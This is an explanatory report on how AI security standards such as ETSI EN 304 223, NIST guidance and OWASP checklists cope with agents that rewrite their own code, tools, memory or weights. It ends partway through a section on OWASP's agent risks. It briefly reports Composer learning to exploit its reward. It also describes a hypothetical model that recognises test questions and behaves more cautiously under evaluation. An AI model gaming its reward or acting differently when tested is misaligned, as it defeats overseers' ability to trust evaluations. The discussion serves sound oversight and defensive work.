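# Security standards for AI agents that rewrite their own code or retrain their own weights

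## What does it mean for an AI agent to change its own code or weights?

A self-modifying AI agent is a software system that is built around an AI model and whose own activity changes how it later behaves. The change may be as small as a note in a memory file, or it may alter the numerical weights inside the model. Such agents fit badly with security standards, which are published sets of requirements or recommendations for judging a system's security. An assessor normally examines one version of a product and expects it to stay in service until the developer releases another. An agent that rewrites its own code can differ from the examined version within hours, without a new release.

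An AI agent is a system in which an AI model plans and takes actions through software tools with little step-by-step human direction. It consists of a model and a harness. The model is usually a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its output depends on its weights, which are numbers, typically billions of them, that training sets by small repeated adjustments. The model cannot open a file or run a command without the harness, the ordinary software around it that holds its prompts, tools, memory, permissions and control flow. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides the harness into four parts: one assembles what the model sees at each step, one limits the number of steps and breaks repetitive loops, one turns the model's output into file edits and shell commands, and one runs tests before the agent stops work.

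The harness affects an agent's behavior enough that testing only the model leaves much of the agent untested. Shah and Kathrotia report that when the same model runs in different harnesses, its most common failures depend on the harness's design rather than the model family, and the amount of text it processes per solved task can differ tenfold.

### The usual lifecycle

Developers normally train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and deploy it. A frozen model is one whose weights do not change between releases. To improve it again, developers need training specialists, large computing clusters and a training pipeline, according to *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026). MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* explains that a deployed model can learn a new task from a few examples in a conversation, but loses that knowledge before the next one.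 A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment in training.

Freezing gives an assessor a baseline, a recorded and approved state of the system to compare later changes against. Tests on the baseline then supply assurance, which is confidence, justified by evidence, that the system has the properties its developer claims. Suppose a company claims that its agent never sends customer records outside the company network, and a tester tries a thousand ways of making it do so and fails. This is good evidence about the version tested, but it applies to next week's version only if there is reason to think the relevant behaviour has stayed the same. That reason is easy to give when the model is frozen and its harness is unchanged.

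### Four things an agent can change

An agent can change its memory and prompts, its tools, its harness code, or its weights. In the broad sense, a harness includes prompts, memory and tools, but "harness code" here means only the part that controls the flow of work and enforces permissions. The four differ in how easily a person can see and undo a change.

| What changes | Example | How visible the change is | How reversible it is |
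|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and prompts | The agent saves a note about why its last attempt failed | High: anyone with access can read the text | High: delete the note or restore the old text |
| Tools | The agent writes a new function and keeps it for later tasks | Fairly high: a reviewer can read and test the code, though not foresee every use | Fairly high: remove the function, then look for notes and tools that rely on it |
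| Harness code | The agent changes when it runs tests, or how many attempts it makes | Fairly high: a line-by-line comparison shows the edit, but its effects can spread to other parts | High if someone outside the agent keeps earlier versions |
| Weights | Training on recent conversations shifts the numbers | Low: a comparison shows which numbers moved and little about what the model will now do | Whole checkpoints restore exactly; a single lesson is hard to remove alone |

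The last entry differs slightly from *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which calls text changes reversible but says nobody can precisely roll back weight changes. The claim about weights is too strong, because a developer who has kept last month's checkpoint can load it and have exactly last month's model. However, once training has blended thousands of conversations into the weights, the developer cannot remove the effect of just one. Visibility also has a practical limit. A person can read any single memory entry, but when an agent writes hundreds a day, nobody may be reading them.

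Lin and colleagues put the four into a compact notation. They write the state of an agent at step *t* as

θₜ = (Mₜ, Cₜ, Tₜ, Wₜ)

where M is the model's weights, C its "cognitive resources" (prompts, memory, worked examples and written procedures), T its tools, and W its architecture, meaning the executable workflow that links the parts. W, confusingly, does not stand for weights. One step of change is then

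θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, τₜ, rₜ)

Here τ is the record of what the agent observed, what it did and how it turned out, and r is the feedback, which may be a score, a written criticism or just success or failure. For example, a coding agent might fail a task because its editing tool can only replace whole files. The log of the attempt is τ and the failed test is r. Applying the rule f might add a warning to C, put a better editing tool in T, insert a check into W, or train M on a corrected example. For a frozen product between releases, θₜ₊₁ equals θₜ.

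In this formula, f can be part of the agent. If the code that proposes and selects changes is part of W, an agent that can edit W can also change how it makes its next edit. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses different letters for nearly the same four parts, with W for the tools, so the symbols in the two papers' formulas are not interchangeable.

Lin and colleagues call an agent "self-evolving" if its changes meet three conditions. The changes must be directed by some signal of success and persist beyond the current session. They must also be autonomous, meaning that the agent decides when and what to change without a person approving each step, although people may set outer limits. An agent that stores every conversation in a memory file fails the first condition, because nothing steers what it keeps. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, fails the autonomy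 condition because people tuned it with human ratings. Voyager, an agent that writes reusable skills for itself, meets all three conditions.

These conditions are too narrow for security purposes. An attacker who plants a sentence in the memory of the agent that stores everything has changed its future behaviour, whether or not a success signal was involved. The broader term self-modification covers such cases. It means a lasting change to an agent's weights, harness, tools or memory that the agent makes or that its own activity causes.

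### An agent that edits its own harness

The idea of a program that improves itself by rewriting its code predates language models. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite increased its expected utility (*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, 2026). Nobody can produce such proofs for realistic programs, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

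The run begins with a single coding agent, made up of a frozen model (Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and a bare harness with two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. An archive holds every agent kept so far. In each round, a selection program picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring but gives every agent some chance. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a benchmark, proposes one feature that it lacks, and adds that feature to its own code, which produces a new agent. The new agent then attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it moves on to a larger set. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repair tasks in Python, the strongest candidates attempt 200 tasks.

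A new agent enters the archive if it compiles and can still edit a codebase, even if it scores poorly. Its score affects how often it becomes a parent. The line of descent that led to the best agent on SWE-bench includes two versions that did worse than their parents. A stricter acceptance gate (a check that a proposed change must pass before it takes effect) would have ended that line.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run, the score on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These gains came from the sort of changes a human engineer would make. The agents gave themselves a tool that views files by line and replaces chosen strings, and a workflow that tries a task several times and has another model pick the best attempt.

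The model's weights did not change. When Zhang and colleagues later tested a different frozen model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 19.0% of the tasks in the original harness and 59.5% in the evolved one. An assessor who checked only that the agent still used the approved model would have correctly confirmed that it did, but missed that the agent could now solve about three times as many tasks.

The agents edited only their own code. The researchers fixed the archive and the rule for choosing parents, chose the benchmarks, and ran everything in an isolated sandbox with strict time limits. They did not deploy the resulting agents in real development work. Other systems are less restricted. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that Hyperagents and Gödel Agent also let agents edit the modification procedure itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent,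 which changes its own tools while working on a task, so there is no separate testing period before it uses the changed tools.

### A model that writes its own training data

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, turned to the weights. Their system, SEAL, gives a model a passage of text and asks it to list the passage's implications. This output is a "self-edit". Training code then fine-tunes the model on it, meaning that it trains the existing model a little further, and the model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. In the notation above, only M changes:

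M′ = SFT(M, SE)

where SE is the self-edit and SFT is supervised fine-tuning, or training on examples of the text the model should produce. To keep this cheap, SEAL trains a small set of added numbers (a "low-rank adapter") and leaves the bulk of the model alone.

A second, outer loop teaches the model to write better self-edits through reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a reward. For each passage, the model writes five candidate self-edits. The training code tries each one on a separate copy of the model and rewards the candidate that most improves the answers. Each trial takes 30 to 45 seconds because the code has to train and test a model to evaluate each self-edit.

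With a model of 7 billion weights, training on the passage alone barely helped, raising accuracy from 32.7% to 33.5%. Training on notes the model wrote before the outer loop had improved them gave 39.7%. After two rounds of the outer loop, accuracy reached 47.0%, slightly better than with notes from OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1 (46.3%). In a second experiment, a model of 1 billion weights chose its own training settings for visual puzzles, including the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. Success rose from 20% to 72.5%, though on only eight test puzzles, which the researchers had picked because a hand-made configuration could solve all of them. These experiments used small models on selected tasks, and the gains from earlier edits shrank as new ones were added. The mechanism still works, and it doesn't depend on the model being small.

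SEAL leaves the model less freedom than its name suggests. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit broadly, as any executable procedure by which a system intends to modify itself. It treats SEAL as a narrow case in which the model supplies data and settings to a fixed training routine. The researchers' code runs that routine and evaluates the updated model.

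In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), an open model with 27 billion weights examined its own failures and edited its weights directly, without a training routine. The edits made it 6.6 percentage points more accurate on 490 problems it had never seen. They required no change to the prompt or harness, so inspecting those parts would not have revealed them. The edits are short programs, and the researchers say that people can read and undo them like any tracked software change, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). If that holds for larger edits, they would be easier to reverse than weight changes made by training, though readers would still have to guess at their side effects. The same article reports that smaller models in the family either made no edit or made edits that broke them.

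In that experiment, every session started from the original weights. In *Self-WSP* (2026), one model uses its current weights both to propose edits to them and to solve the practice questions, so each edit that is kept changes how the model proposes the next. An edit is kept only if the changed model solves enough additional questions across two batches without doing worse on either. People still limit which weights can be changed. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026), the editing instructions rule out changes to the layers that turn text into numbers and back, and the software blocks such changes from being saved.

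### A product that learns from its users

The third system, Composer, is a commercial coding model from Cursor, the maker of a widely used code editor. It reads and edits files, runs shell commands and searches the web inside Cursor's harness. Its initial training was ordinary. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company took Kimi K2.5, an open model, trained it further on code, and then applied reinforcement learning on simulated coding tasks in the same harness that its customers use.

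What came after release is less ordinary. In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, set out a cycle that runs on real customers:

1. Customers work with the current checkpoint, and software in the editor records how they respond to what it does.
2. Data pipelines turn billions of tokens (fragments of text) from these sessions into reward signals.
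3. Training code calculates an adjustment to all the weights and applies it.
4. The company runs the new checkpoint against its test suites, among them CursorBench, which draws its tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers.
5. If the tests show no significant regression, the company deploys the checkpoint, and the cycle starts again.

The cycle takes about five hours, so running it continuously would produce nearly five checkpoints a day, or about 1,750 a year. The cycle is fast because this kind of training works best on data from the same model it is adjusting. Older data makes training harder and raises the risk of pushing a behaviour too far, so a developer who slowed the cycle to fit an assessor's schedule would lose some of the benefit. The benefit per update is modest. In a live comparison on Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the customer's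 code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

Composer is best treated as a borderline case of self-modification. It does not choose when to train or on what, and Cursor's staff built the pipeline, defined the reward and set the tests, so on a strict reading it fails the autonomy condition of Lin and colleagues. But the agent's own activity drives every update, and can do so in ways the company did not intend. Jackson and colleagues describe two occasions on which the model learned to exploit the reward. Composer belongs in this discussion because an assessor needs to know whether the system in service is still the one that was tested, and the answer does not depend on who runs the training.

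Who runs the training matters for responsibility. The company that trains Composer can stop the cycle, keep every checkpoint and answer questions about them. Researchers were in a similar position with the Darwin Gödel Machine and SEAL. In all three systems, people also supplied the evaluator, which is the tests or scoring code used to decide whether a changed agent is better. An agent that rewrites its tools on a customer's own machine may have nobody to do these things.

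SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and the editor became Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). The five-hour figure predates the sale.

### What is common now, and what is still research

Most coding agents change a lot of code, but none of it is their own. An agent that fixes a bug in a shop's payment page changes the shop's product, but the next customer gets an agent with the same weights and harness as before. Existing practices for code from outside contributors can cover the fix. Self-modification uses the same tools but applies them to the agent itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, is a coding agent that someone set to edit its own repository. Some cases fall in between. A coding agent may leave a file of project notes that it will read as instructions in its next session, and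 that file is part of its memory even though it sits in the customer's repository. AI companies' use of their models to help build successor models is a larger in-between case.

Of the four kinds of change, lasting memory is already a common product feature. PromptQL's *AI Tool That Learns From Team Corrections and Gets Smarter Over Time* (2026), a vendor's comparison of workplace tools, lists several that remember what users tell them. Glean, for example, stores memories for each user and lets that user edit or delete them. Agents that write and keep their own tools exist as open-source frameworks, such as Hermes, which Lin and colleagues examined. Human engineers still write most harness code. Shah and Kathrotia classify the well-known commercial coding harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex CLI, as manually engineered. Harnesses that rewrite themselves appear mainly in benchmark experiments.

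Direct self-editing of weights is still confined to the laboratory, as is a Google Research method described in Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*. In that method, a model has scheduled offline "sleep" phases that move what it picked up in use into its long-term weights, under training rules that people set. Retraining from live use, by contrast, is becoming a commercial product. Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 that the start-up Trajectory connects an open model to a customer's working applications, collects data on its performance, and retrains it automatically. Trajectory's customers include Nvidia and Harvey, which uses it to train models on contract analysis. The founders insist that people keep control of the process. If so, these models would be in much the same borderline position as Composer, but spread across many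 companies, each with its own changing version.

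## What do general AI security standards take as fixed?

General AI security standards mostly assume that a person or organisation makes each change, works on it away from the live system, and has time to test the result before customers use it. They rarely state this outright. The wording of individual requirements implies it, so readers have to go clause by clause to find out which requirements a self-changing agent breaks.

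The most useful standard to read this way is ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), usually cited as EN 304 223. ETSI, a European standards body, adopted it on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw anything that conflicted with it. It grew out of DSIT's *AI cyber security code of practice* (2025), a voluntary code from Britain's technology ministry. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes the standard's 13 principles, which cover five stages of a system's life, from design to disposal. Each principle contains numbered provisions, which are requirements if they use "shall" and recommendations if they use "should".

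Testing this standard against agents is fair because ETSI offers it for them. ETSI (2026) scheduled a talk on EN 304 223 as the baseline for "agentic AI" at its October 2026 security conference, with Scott Cadzow, chair of its committee on securing AI, as the speaker.

Six parts of the standard depend heavily on how a system changes. In the table, a part "holds" if the developer of a self-changing system can meet it and users still get the protection ETSI intended. It "strains" if this takes much more work or a generous reading of the text. It "fails" if nobody can meet it, or if meeting it no longer protects anyone. The rating often depends on whether a company runs the updates, as Cursor does with its coding model Composer, or the agent edits itself while in use.

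| Part of EN 304 223 | Wording | What it assumes | A company retrains the model from live use | The agent edits itself in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer role (clause 4) | definition | A person or organisation answers for each change | Holds | Strains |
| Separate environments for tuning (5.2.2-3) | shall | Changes happen away from live use | Strains | Fails |
| Published hashes (5.2.4-1.2) | shall | A delivered file stays the same | Holds | Fails |
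| Testing before release (5.2.5-1) | shall | Every change arrives in a release, with time to test it | Strains | Fails |
| Notice before model updates (5.2.3-4) | shall | Someone knows in advance what will change | Fails | Fails |
| Major updates tested as new versions (5.4.1-2) | should | Large changes arrive in one piece | Strains | Fails |

### Who changes the system, and where

ETSI defines a Developer as any business, organisation or individual "responsible for creating or adapting an AI model and/or system". An agent is none of these, so it can't be the Developer of its own changes. The definition still applies to self-modifying agents because the Developer is whoever is responsible for the changes, even if the agent makes them itself. For example, Cursor is the Developer of Composer, even though no employee decides what Composer will learn from a particular update.

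An agent that writes new tools for itself on a customer's computer is a harder case, because the ETSI standard does not settle whether the vendor or the customer has a Developer's duties, which include security testing and an audit trail. The vendor created the system, but the customer's use of it led to the new tools. ETSI calls the customer a System Operator, meaning an organisation that deploys or maintains a system, but one organisation can hold several roles. ETSI also notes that operators who make changes can count as providers under the EU's AI Act. A law firm whose agent wrote a script overnight might therefore acquire a Developer's duties, or the vendor might keep those duties for a script it has never seen.

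Provision 5.2.2-3 requires Developers to create dedicated environments for development and model tuning. Technical controls must keep these environments separate and give people and programs only the access they need. Training data from non-public sources may be present only in these environments.

A company that learns from live use can still run the training on separate machines. The rule about data is harder to apply, because the training data is what customers typed into the live product a few hours earlier. An assessor would have to read the rule as covering only the copy the company selects for training. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which accompanied an earlier version of the standard, suggests anonymised or synthetic data for development. Anonymised sessions might still be useful for this kind of training, but synthetic ones would defeat its purpose.

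An agent that edits its tools in the middle of a task, as Live-SWE-Agent does, develops its software in the same environment where it does its work. Limiting an agent's access to what it needs does not stop it from changing its own code if self-modification is part of the product's function, because the agent then needs permission to write to that code.

### What a hash can confirm

A cryptographic hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even one number in the file changes the string. Provision 5.2.4-1.2 requires Developers to publish hashes for the model components they supply to others, so that recipients can check that their files are genuine.

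Suppose a hospital downloads an open model, confirms that its hash matches the published one, and then lets the model learn from staff corrections. A month later, the hash no longer matches. It would also fail to match if an intruder had replaced the weights, so the hospital can no longer use the hash to distinguish learning from tampering.

When a company makes the updates, it can easily publish a new hash with each one. Customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, and ETSI's guide advises providers of such models to keep the hashes internally and supply them when, for example, a cloud reseller hosts the model. A hash identifies a file but doesn't show whether anyone tested it. The provision also covers only model components, so it doesn't apply to changes to the harness, such as those the Darwin Gödel Machine makes.

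### Testing a system that changes every five hours

Under ETSI provision 5.2.5-1, Developers must ensure that every model, application and system they release has been tested as part of a security assessment. Each Composer checkpoint is a release, so each one needs testing. But ETSI sets no minimum length or depth for the tests, so a ten-minute automated run could arguably count. Jackson and colleagues do not mention security tests among Cursor's checks before deployment, though a company blog post may not list every check.

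Thorough security testing usually takes much longer than that. ETSI recommends independent testers with relevant skills. Its guide also suggests penetration testing, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, and red teaming, which here means similar attacks on the model's behaviour. Suppose that such a test takes two weeks, or 336 hours. If a test lasts *D* hours and the system changes every *T* hours, the results arrive *D*/*T* versions late:

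336 / 5 ≈ 67

The testers' report therefore describes a model that the company has since updated 67 times. One team testing without a break would finish 26 two-week tests a year, covering about 1.5% of the roughly 1,750 checkpoints produced in that time. To test every checkpoint, the company would need about 67 teams working at once, and each checkpoint would still wait two weeks for its results. One of the guide's examples is a company chatbot that gets a penetration test once a year. At Composer's pace, that test would examine one version in about 1,750.

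These figures are upper bounds, because Jackson and colleagues give five hours as the shortest interval between releases. A model retrained every night would be only 14 versions ahead of the tested version by the end of a two-week test.

The number of versions also matters less than how much they differ. If nothing relevant to security has changed in 67 updates, the old report is still accurate, but small changes can add up. For example, if a model refuses 99% of requests to write malicious software and each update makes a refusal 0.1% less likely than it was before, the model would refuse about 93% of such requests after 67 updates and about 17% after a year. These rates are invented, and real updates would not all change the refusal rate in the same direction. Still, a test that compared each version only with the previous one would need to detect a drop of a tenth of a percentage point,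 and most tests are too small for that.

The provision does not cover changes an agent makes to itself between releases. If the agent writes a tool on Tuesday and uses it on Wednesday, no release has occurred. The vendor can truthfully show that it tested everything it released, even though nobody has tested the tool.

### Notice and "major" updates

Provision 5.2.3-4 requires System Operators to tell users before updating a model. ETSI's guide suggests at least a month's notice and a preview of at least a month. An agent that produced a checkpoint every five hours would produce 144 in 30 days, so a customer who spent the month evaluating the preview would have tested a model no longer in service.

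An operator could arguably satisfy the wording by posting a permanent notice that the model changes several times a day. Customers still could not prepare for any particular change, because even the company does not know what the model will learn next until training has finished. A more useful remedy is the versioned access that ETSI recommends in provision 5.4.1-3, where the developer keeps a fixed version available for customers to evaluate. In one of the guide's examples, a provider runs a beta programme every quarter, but Composer would go through nearly 440 checkpoints in that time. Customers on the fixed version would get notice of changes, but they would have to give up the continuous updates.

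Provision 5.4.1-2 recommends that Developers treat a major update as a new version and repeat the security testing. ETSI doesn't define "major", but the guide's examples are all changes that someone decides to make on a known day: a chatbot's owner switches to a new generation of language model, a fraud-detection company retrains on new datasets, and a platform adds new ways for other software to connect to it.

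A self-changing agent may never make a single major change. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents improved by adding one feature at a time, and a reviewer could reasonably have called each addition minor. The standard has no rule for adding up small changes. Lawmakers have similar difficulty deciding when a modified product becomes a new one.

A less prominent provision, 5.1.3-1.1, is stricter. It requires threat modelling and risk management for security risks that arise when someone adds or updates a setting, at any stage of the system's life. It sets no minimum size for the change. An agent that adjusts its own settings every hour would need an hourly risk review, which only software could carry out.

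### The provisions that still work

ETSI did consider systems that learn. Provision 5.2.1-4.1 requires checks on data and inputs, including the removal of errors and malicious content. Developers must repeat these checks when they revise a model in response to user feedback or "continuous learning". A company can meet this requirement however often it retrains, because software can check each batch of data. Deciding what the software should look for is harder. The guide mentions scanning for duplicates, bias and offensive language, but if a customer kept rejecting secure code in favour of insecure code, the record would look like ordinary feedback.

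The requirements for version control and an audit trail also hold, as long as the agent's changes pass through the systems that keep those records. The guide suggests raising an alert whenever a model's weights change outside the normal deployment pipeline. An agent that edited its weights directly would trigger this alert every time. Its developer could switch the alert off or make the agent submit its edits to the pipeline, where they would be tested and logged. The second option would make the agent much more like Composer, whose updates most of the provisions can handle.

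Provision 5.2.1-3.1 recommends that System Operators be able to restore "a known good state". According to the guide, this can be difficult with continuous learning or frequent updates, and sometimes a developer will have to train a new model instead. Part of the difficulty is knowing which state was good. If malicious data entered training three weeks ago and the tests missed it, about 100 Composer checkpoints would carry its effects. The operator would need a copy from before then, and a customer of a hosted model has no copies.

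ETSI also recommends monitoring for "sudden or gradual changes in behaviour that could affect security". Such monitoring suits a self-changing agent better than any test before release, because it examines the system people are using.

EN 304 223 requires an organisation to have a recovery plan, but it only recommends the three measures that a changing system needs most: monitoring, a good state that can be restored, and new tests after major updates. This is tolerable for a frozen model, because the test before release provides most of the assurance. For a self-changing agent, changing "should" to "shall" for these measures would probably achieve more than adding a new chapter of principles.

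### How other general standards compare

SP 800-218A, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in July 2024, adds AI recommendations to the agency's general framework for secure software development. One is to retest a model when its developer retrains it. Unlike ETSI's provision on updates, this recommendation is not limited to major changes. Read literally, it would mean retesting Composer about 1,750 times a year, though NIST does not specify how thorough each test must be.

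ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work. Auditors certify the organisation rather than a version of its product. The organisation has to control planned changes, review the consequences of unintended ones and reassess its risks when significant changes are due. It can meet these requirements while releasing fast updates, but the certificate is weak evidence about whether the version a customer is using today is secure.

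The newest of these standards, ISO/IEC 27090, *Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems*, was published on 14 October 2026 and is meant to inform organisations about threats specific to AI. ISO27001security, a website about this family of standards, said the draft spent about a page on each threat, covering its consequences and ways to detect and reduce it. Such advice does not depend on a release schedule, but it gives an assessor little to check a particular update against. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a European standard written to support the AI Act's cybersecurity rules, is still a draft.

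Requirements for the computing platform an agent runs on are less affected when the agent changes itself. In 2026, ETSI published TS 104 033, a specification for computing platforms that host AI. The specification includes a start-up check that system components are unaltered and protection for AI-related logs against alteration or deletion, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026). An agent can rewrite its own tools without altering any of those components, so the platform can stay fixed while the agent changes.

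The most detailed rules on change come from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that writes security checklists for software. Its AI Security Verification Standard has a chapter, *Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control*, with requirements at three levels of strictness. Even the lowest level requires automated security tests with pass and fail thresholds before deployment. A developer could run these tests every five hours. At the second level, the tests must also cover an agent's workflows, tools and memory. Every model change must leave an unalterable record of who made it and the state before and after. A rollback must restore the weights, settings and any separate safety models together, so that an old model does not run with a new filter.

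Some of OWASP's other requirements would stop self-modification, or at least slow it to the pace of human review. An authorised party must sign the weights and settings, and the system must refuse to load anything unsigned, including weights that an agent has edited itself. A developer could have the pipeline sign new files automatically, but the signature would only confirm where a file came from, not that a person had approved it. OWASP also requires peer review of training settings and prompt templates before a developer uses them in training. In one of the SEAL experiments, the model chose its own learning rate, and each choice would have needed approval.

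OWASP also covers customers who use a model on someone else's servers, where the provider may change it without notice. At the second level, any such change must trigger a new security evaluation before the customer uses the model again for high-risk work. If the provider updates the model every five hours and the evaluation takes a day, the customer can never use the latest version for that work. At the strictest level, if the provider reveals too little about which model is running or when it changes, the customer's system must stop or wait for explicit approval. Customers who followed these rules would have a strong reason to demand a fixed version.

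### Do evaluations of learning systems expire?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues more broadly against relying on pre-release tests. It describes a government institute that receives a model *M*, tests it and writes a report, after which the developer releases *M*. If the model learns from its users, they encounter *M′*, then *M″*, and so on, while the report still describes *M*. The essay compares the report's loss of relevance to a half-life.

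Its main example is CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that passes its security tests and then learns from users for six months. Several things could then go wrong without an attacker. CodeBot might learn ways to exploit software flaws from researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons. It might become less willing to refuse, because users who object to a refusal often turn out to have a good reason. Or it might learn to recognise the style of test questions and behave more cautiously when it sees them, so that tests no longer show how it treats ordinary users.

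The scenarios are thought experiments, and the essay reports no measurements. The mechanism is still plausible, because a model's refusals depend on the weights that further training adjusts, and nothing in an ordinary model protects the refusals from those updates.

The essay warns that continuous testing may fail as a remedy, because a model that learns from its own evaluations may learn to pass them without becoming safer. A company that trains the model can reduce this risk by keeping test sessions out of the training data. That is harder when outside testers use the same interface as customers and the company cannot tell them apart.

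The argument is convincing against anyone who treats a single report as permanently valid. It is less convincing where the essay suggests that learning produces a continuous spectrum with no natural boundary between versions. Composer learns in steps, and someone could store, hash and examine each checkpoint. The difficulty is lack of time, which faster tests can ease. The essay also said in January 2026 that this kind of learning was still some way off for frontier models, the most capable ones, but Cursor described its five-hour cycle two months later. Composer may not count as a frontier model, but it was already a commercial product.

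Defenders of the existing standards can reply that these standards never depended on a single report. An inspector who approves a factory's quality controls does not test every item that leaves it. Similarly, ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation handles change, and ETSI requires version control, audit trails and repeated data checks. ETSI's guide includes the example of a fraud detector that learns online in volatile markets, and suggests regular log analysis to catch poisoning and drift. For automatic security updates, it describes staged releases with regression tests and rollback. On this view, the requirements already cover rapid change, and developers and assessors only need guidance on applying them. Some of that guidance may come from TS 104 216, ETSI's companion document on assessing conformity, which was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's article *ETSI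 sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

For Composer, the reply is largely right. Cursor has a pipeline, a test stage and staff who can stop a release, and an assessor's findings about these can stay valid when the checkpoint changes. But if a short automated run cannot find the weaknesses that experts would find in two weeks, a developer will keep approving insecure versions even if it manages the process well. EN 304 223 sets no minimum standard for the tests, and no limit on how much a system may change after a full assessment before it needs another. Guidance can suggest both, but a developer could ignore the suggestions and still conform.

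The reply does not work for an agent that rewrites its tools on a customer's machine. A process standard needs an organisation to carry out the process, and here nobody checks the change before it is used. Advice about version control will not help a customer who does not know that the agent has written a new tool. Guidance specific to agents may cover part of this. The Oxford essay proposes automatic re-evaluation when a system moves too far from its tested state, detailed logs of what the system learns, and a separation between the parts that learn and the parts that encode safe behaviour. It acknowledges that nobody has fully developed any of these. Automatic re-evaluation would also need an agreed measure of how far an agent has moved, which EN 304 223 does not supply.

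## How far do the newer standards for AI agents fill the gap?

The documents published so far for AI agents mostly score self-modification as a risk or restrict it. A standard could also set out a process for it, stating who approves a change, what tests the change must pass and what record must be kept. The clearest calls for such a process come from organisations that wrote to the US government in early 2026, but the government has not yet published one.

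### What NIST has asked for and published

Those organisations were answering NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The request covers attacks through data that an agent reads or trains on, and backdoors planted in a model. It also covers models that nobody has tampered with but that still cause harm, for example by exploiting a loophole in how their goal is defined. Many security documents leave out this last risk because it involves no attacker.

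The request covers only agents that can cause "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". An agent that sends emails and rewrites its own memory is in scope, but the wording emphasizes the emails. An agent that edited only its own code inside a sandbox, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, would be out of scope until someone gave it access to other systems.

Question 2(d) comes closest to covering self-modification. It asks how patching or updating an agent differs from updating ordinary software. A respondent could have used it to discuss agents that update themselves, but NIST left it out of the nine questions it asked busy respondents to answer first. Question 4(b), which is one of the nine, asks about rolling back an agent's unwanted actions, not the agent itself.

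In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) counted more than 80 substantive replies and recorded which questions many of them addressed. Cognition AI, which makes the coding agent Devin, listed question 2(d) among those it answered. OpenAI, Hugging Face and Lockheed Martin also listed the questions they answered, but did not include 2(d).

In February 2026, NIST followed the request for information with an AI Agent Standards Initiative. The programme supports industry-led standards and open protocols but sets no requirements itself. In May, the agency published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which reports wide agreement among the respondents that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply to agents but need adapting.

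NIST plans to do some of that adapting in its control overlays. SP 800-53 is the agency's catalogue of security controls for information systems, and an overlay tailors the catalogue to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* proposes five, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. In late October 2026 the project page listed a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline of the overlay for predictive AI, but no draft of either agent overlay. (The project's name does not mean that it covers more powerful systems. Under an executive order of September 2026, US agencies now write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence".)

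The single-agent overlay is probably the best place for rules on self-modification, because SP 800-53 already has controls for managing changes. They require an organisation to keep a baseline configuration, review proposed changes to it and keep records of those it approves. The overlay would have to define which of an agent's changes count as configuration changes. If every new memory entry counts, someone must review hundreds a day, but if none do, an agent can give itself a standing instruction that nobody has seen. NIST could count only entries that the agent will later follow as instructions, though software would have to separate those from ordinary facts and would sometimes get it wrong.

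### OWASP's ten risks

OWASP, whose general AI checklist would block or slow most self-modification, published a separate list of risks specific to agents in December 2025, the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* (OWASP, 2025). It developed the list with more than 100 experts and practitioners. Four of the entries are relevant to agents that change themselves.

The supply chain entry (ASI04) covers tools, models and other components that an attacker may have tampered with before the agent uses them. This is a practical problem for agents that extend themselves by downloading skills, which are packages of instructions and code. The security firm Koi found 824 malicious skills among about 10,700 on the marketplace ClawHub, or about one in 13, according to *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to NIST from the Foundation for Defense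 of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank.

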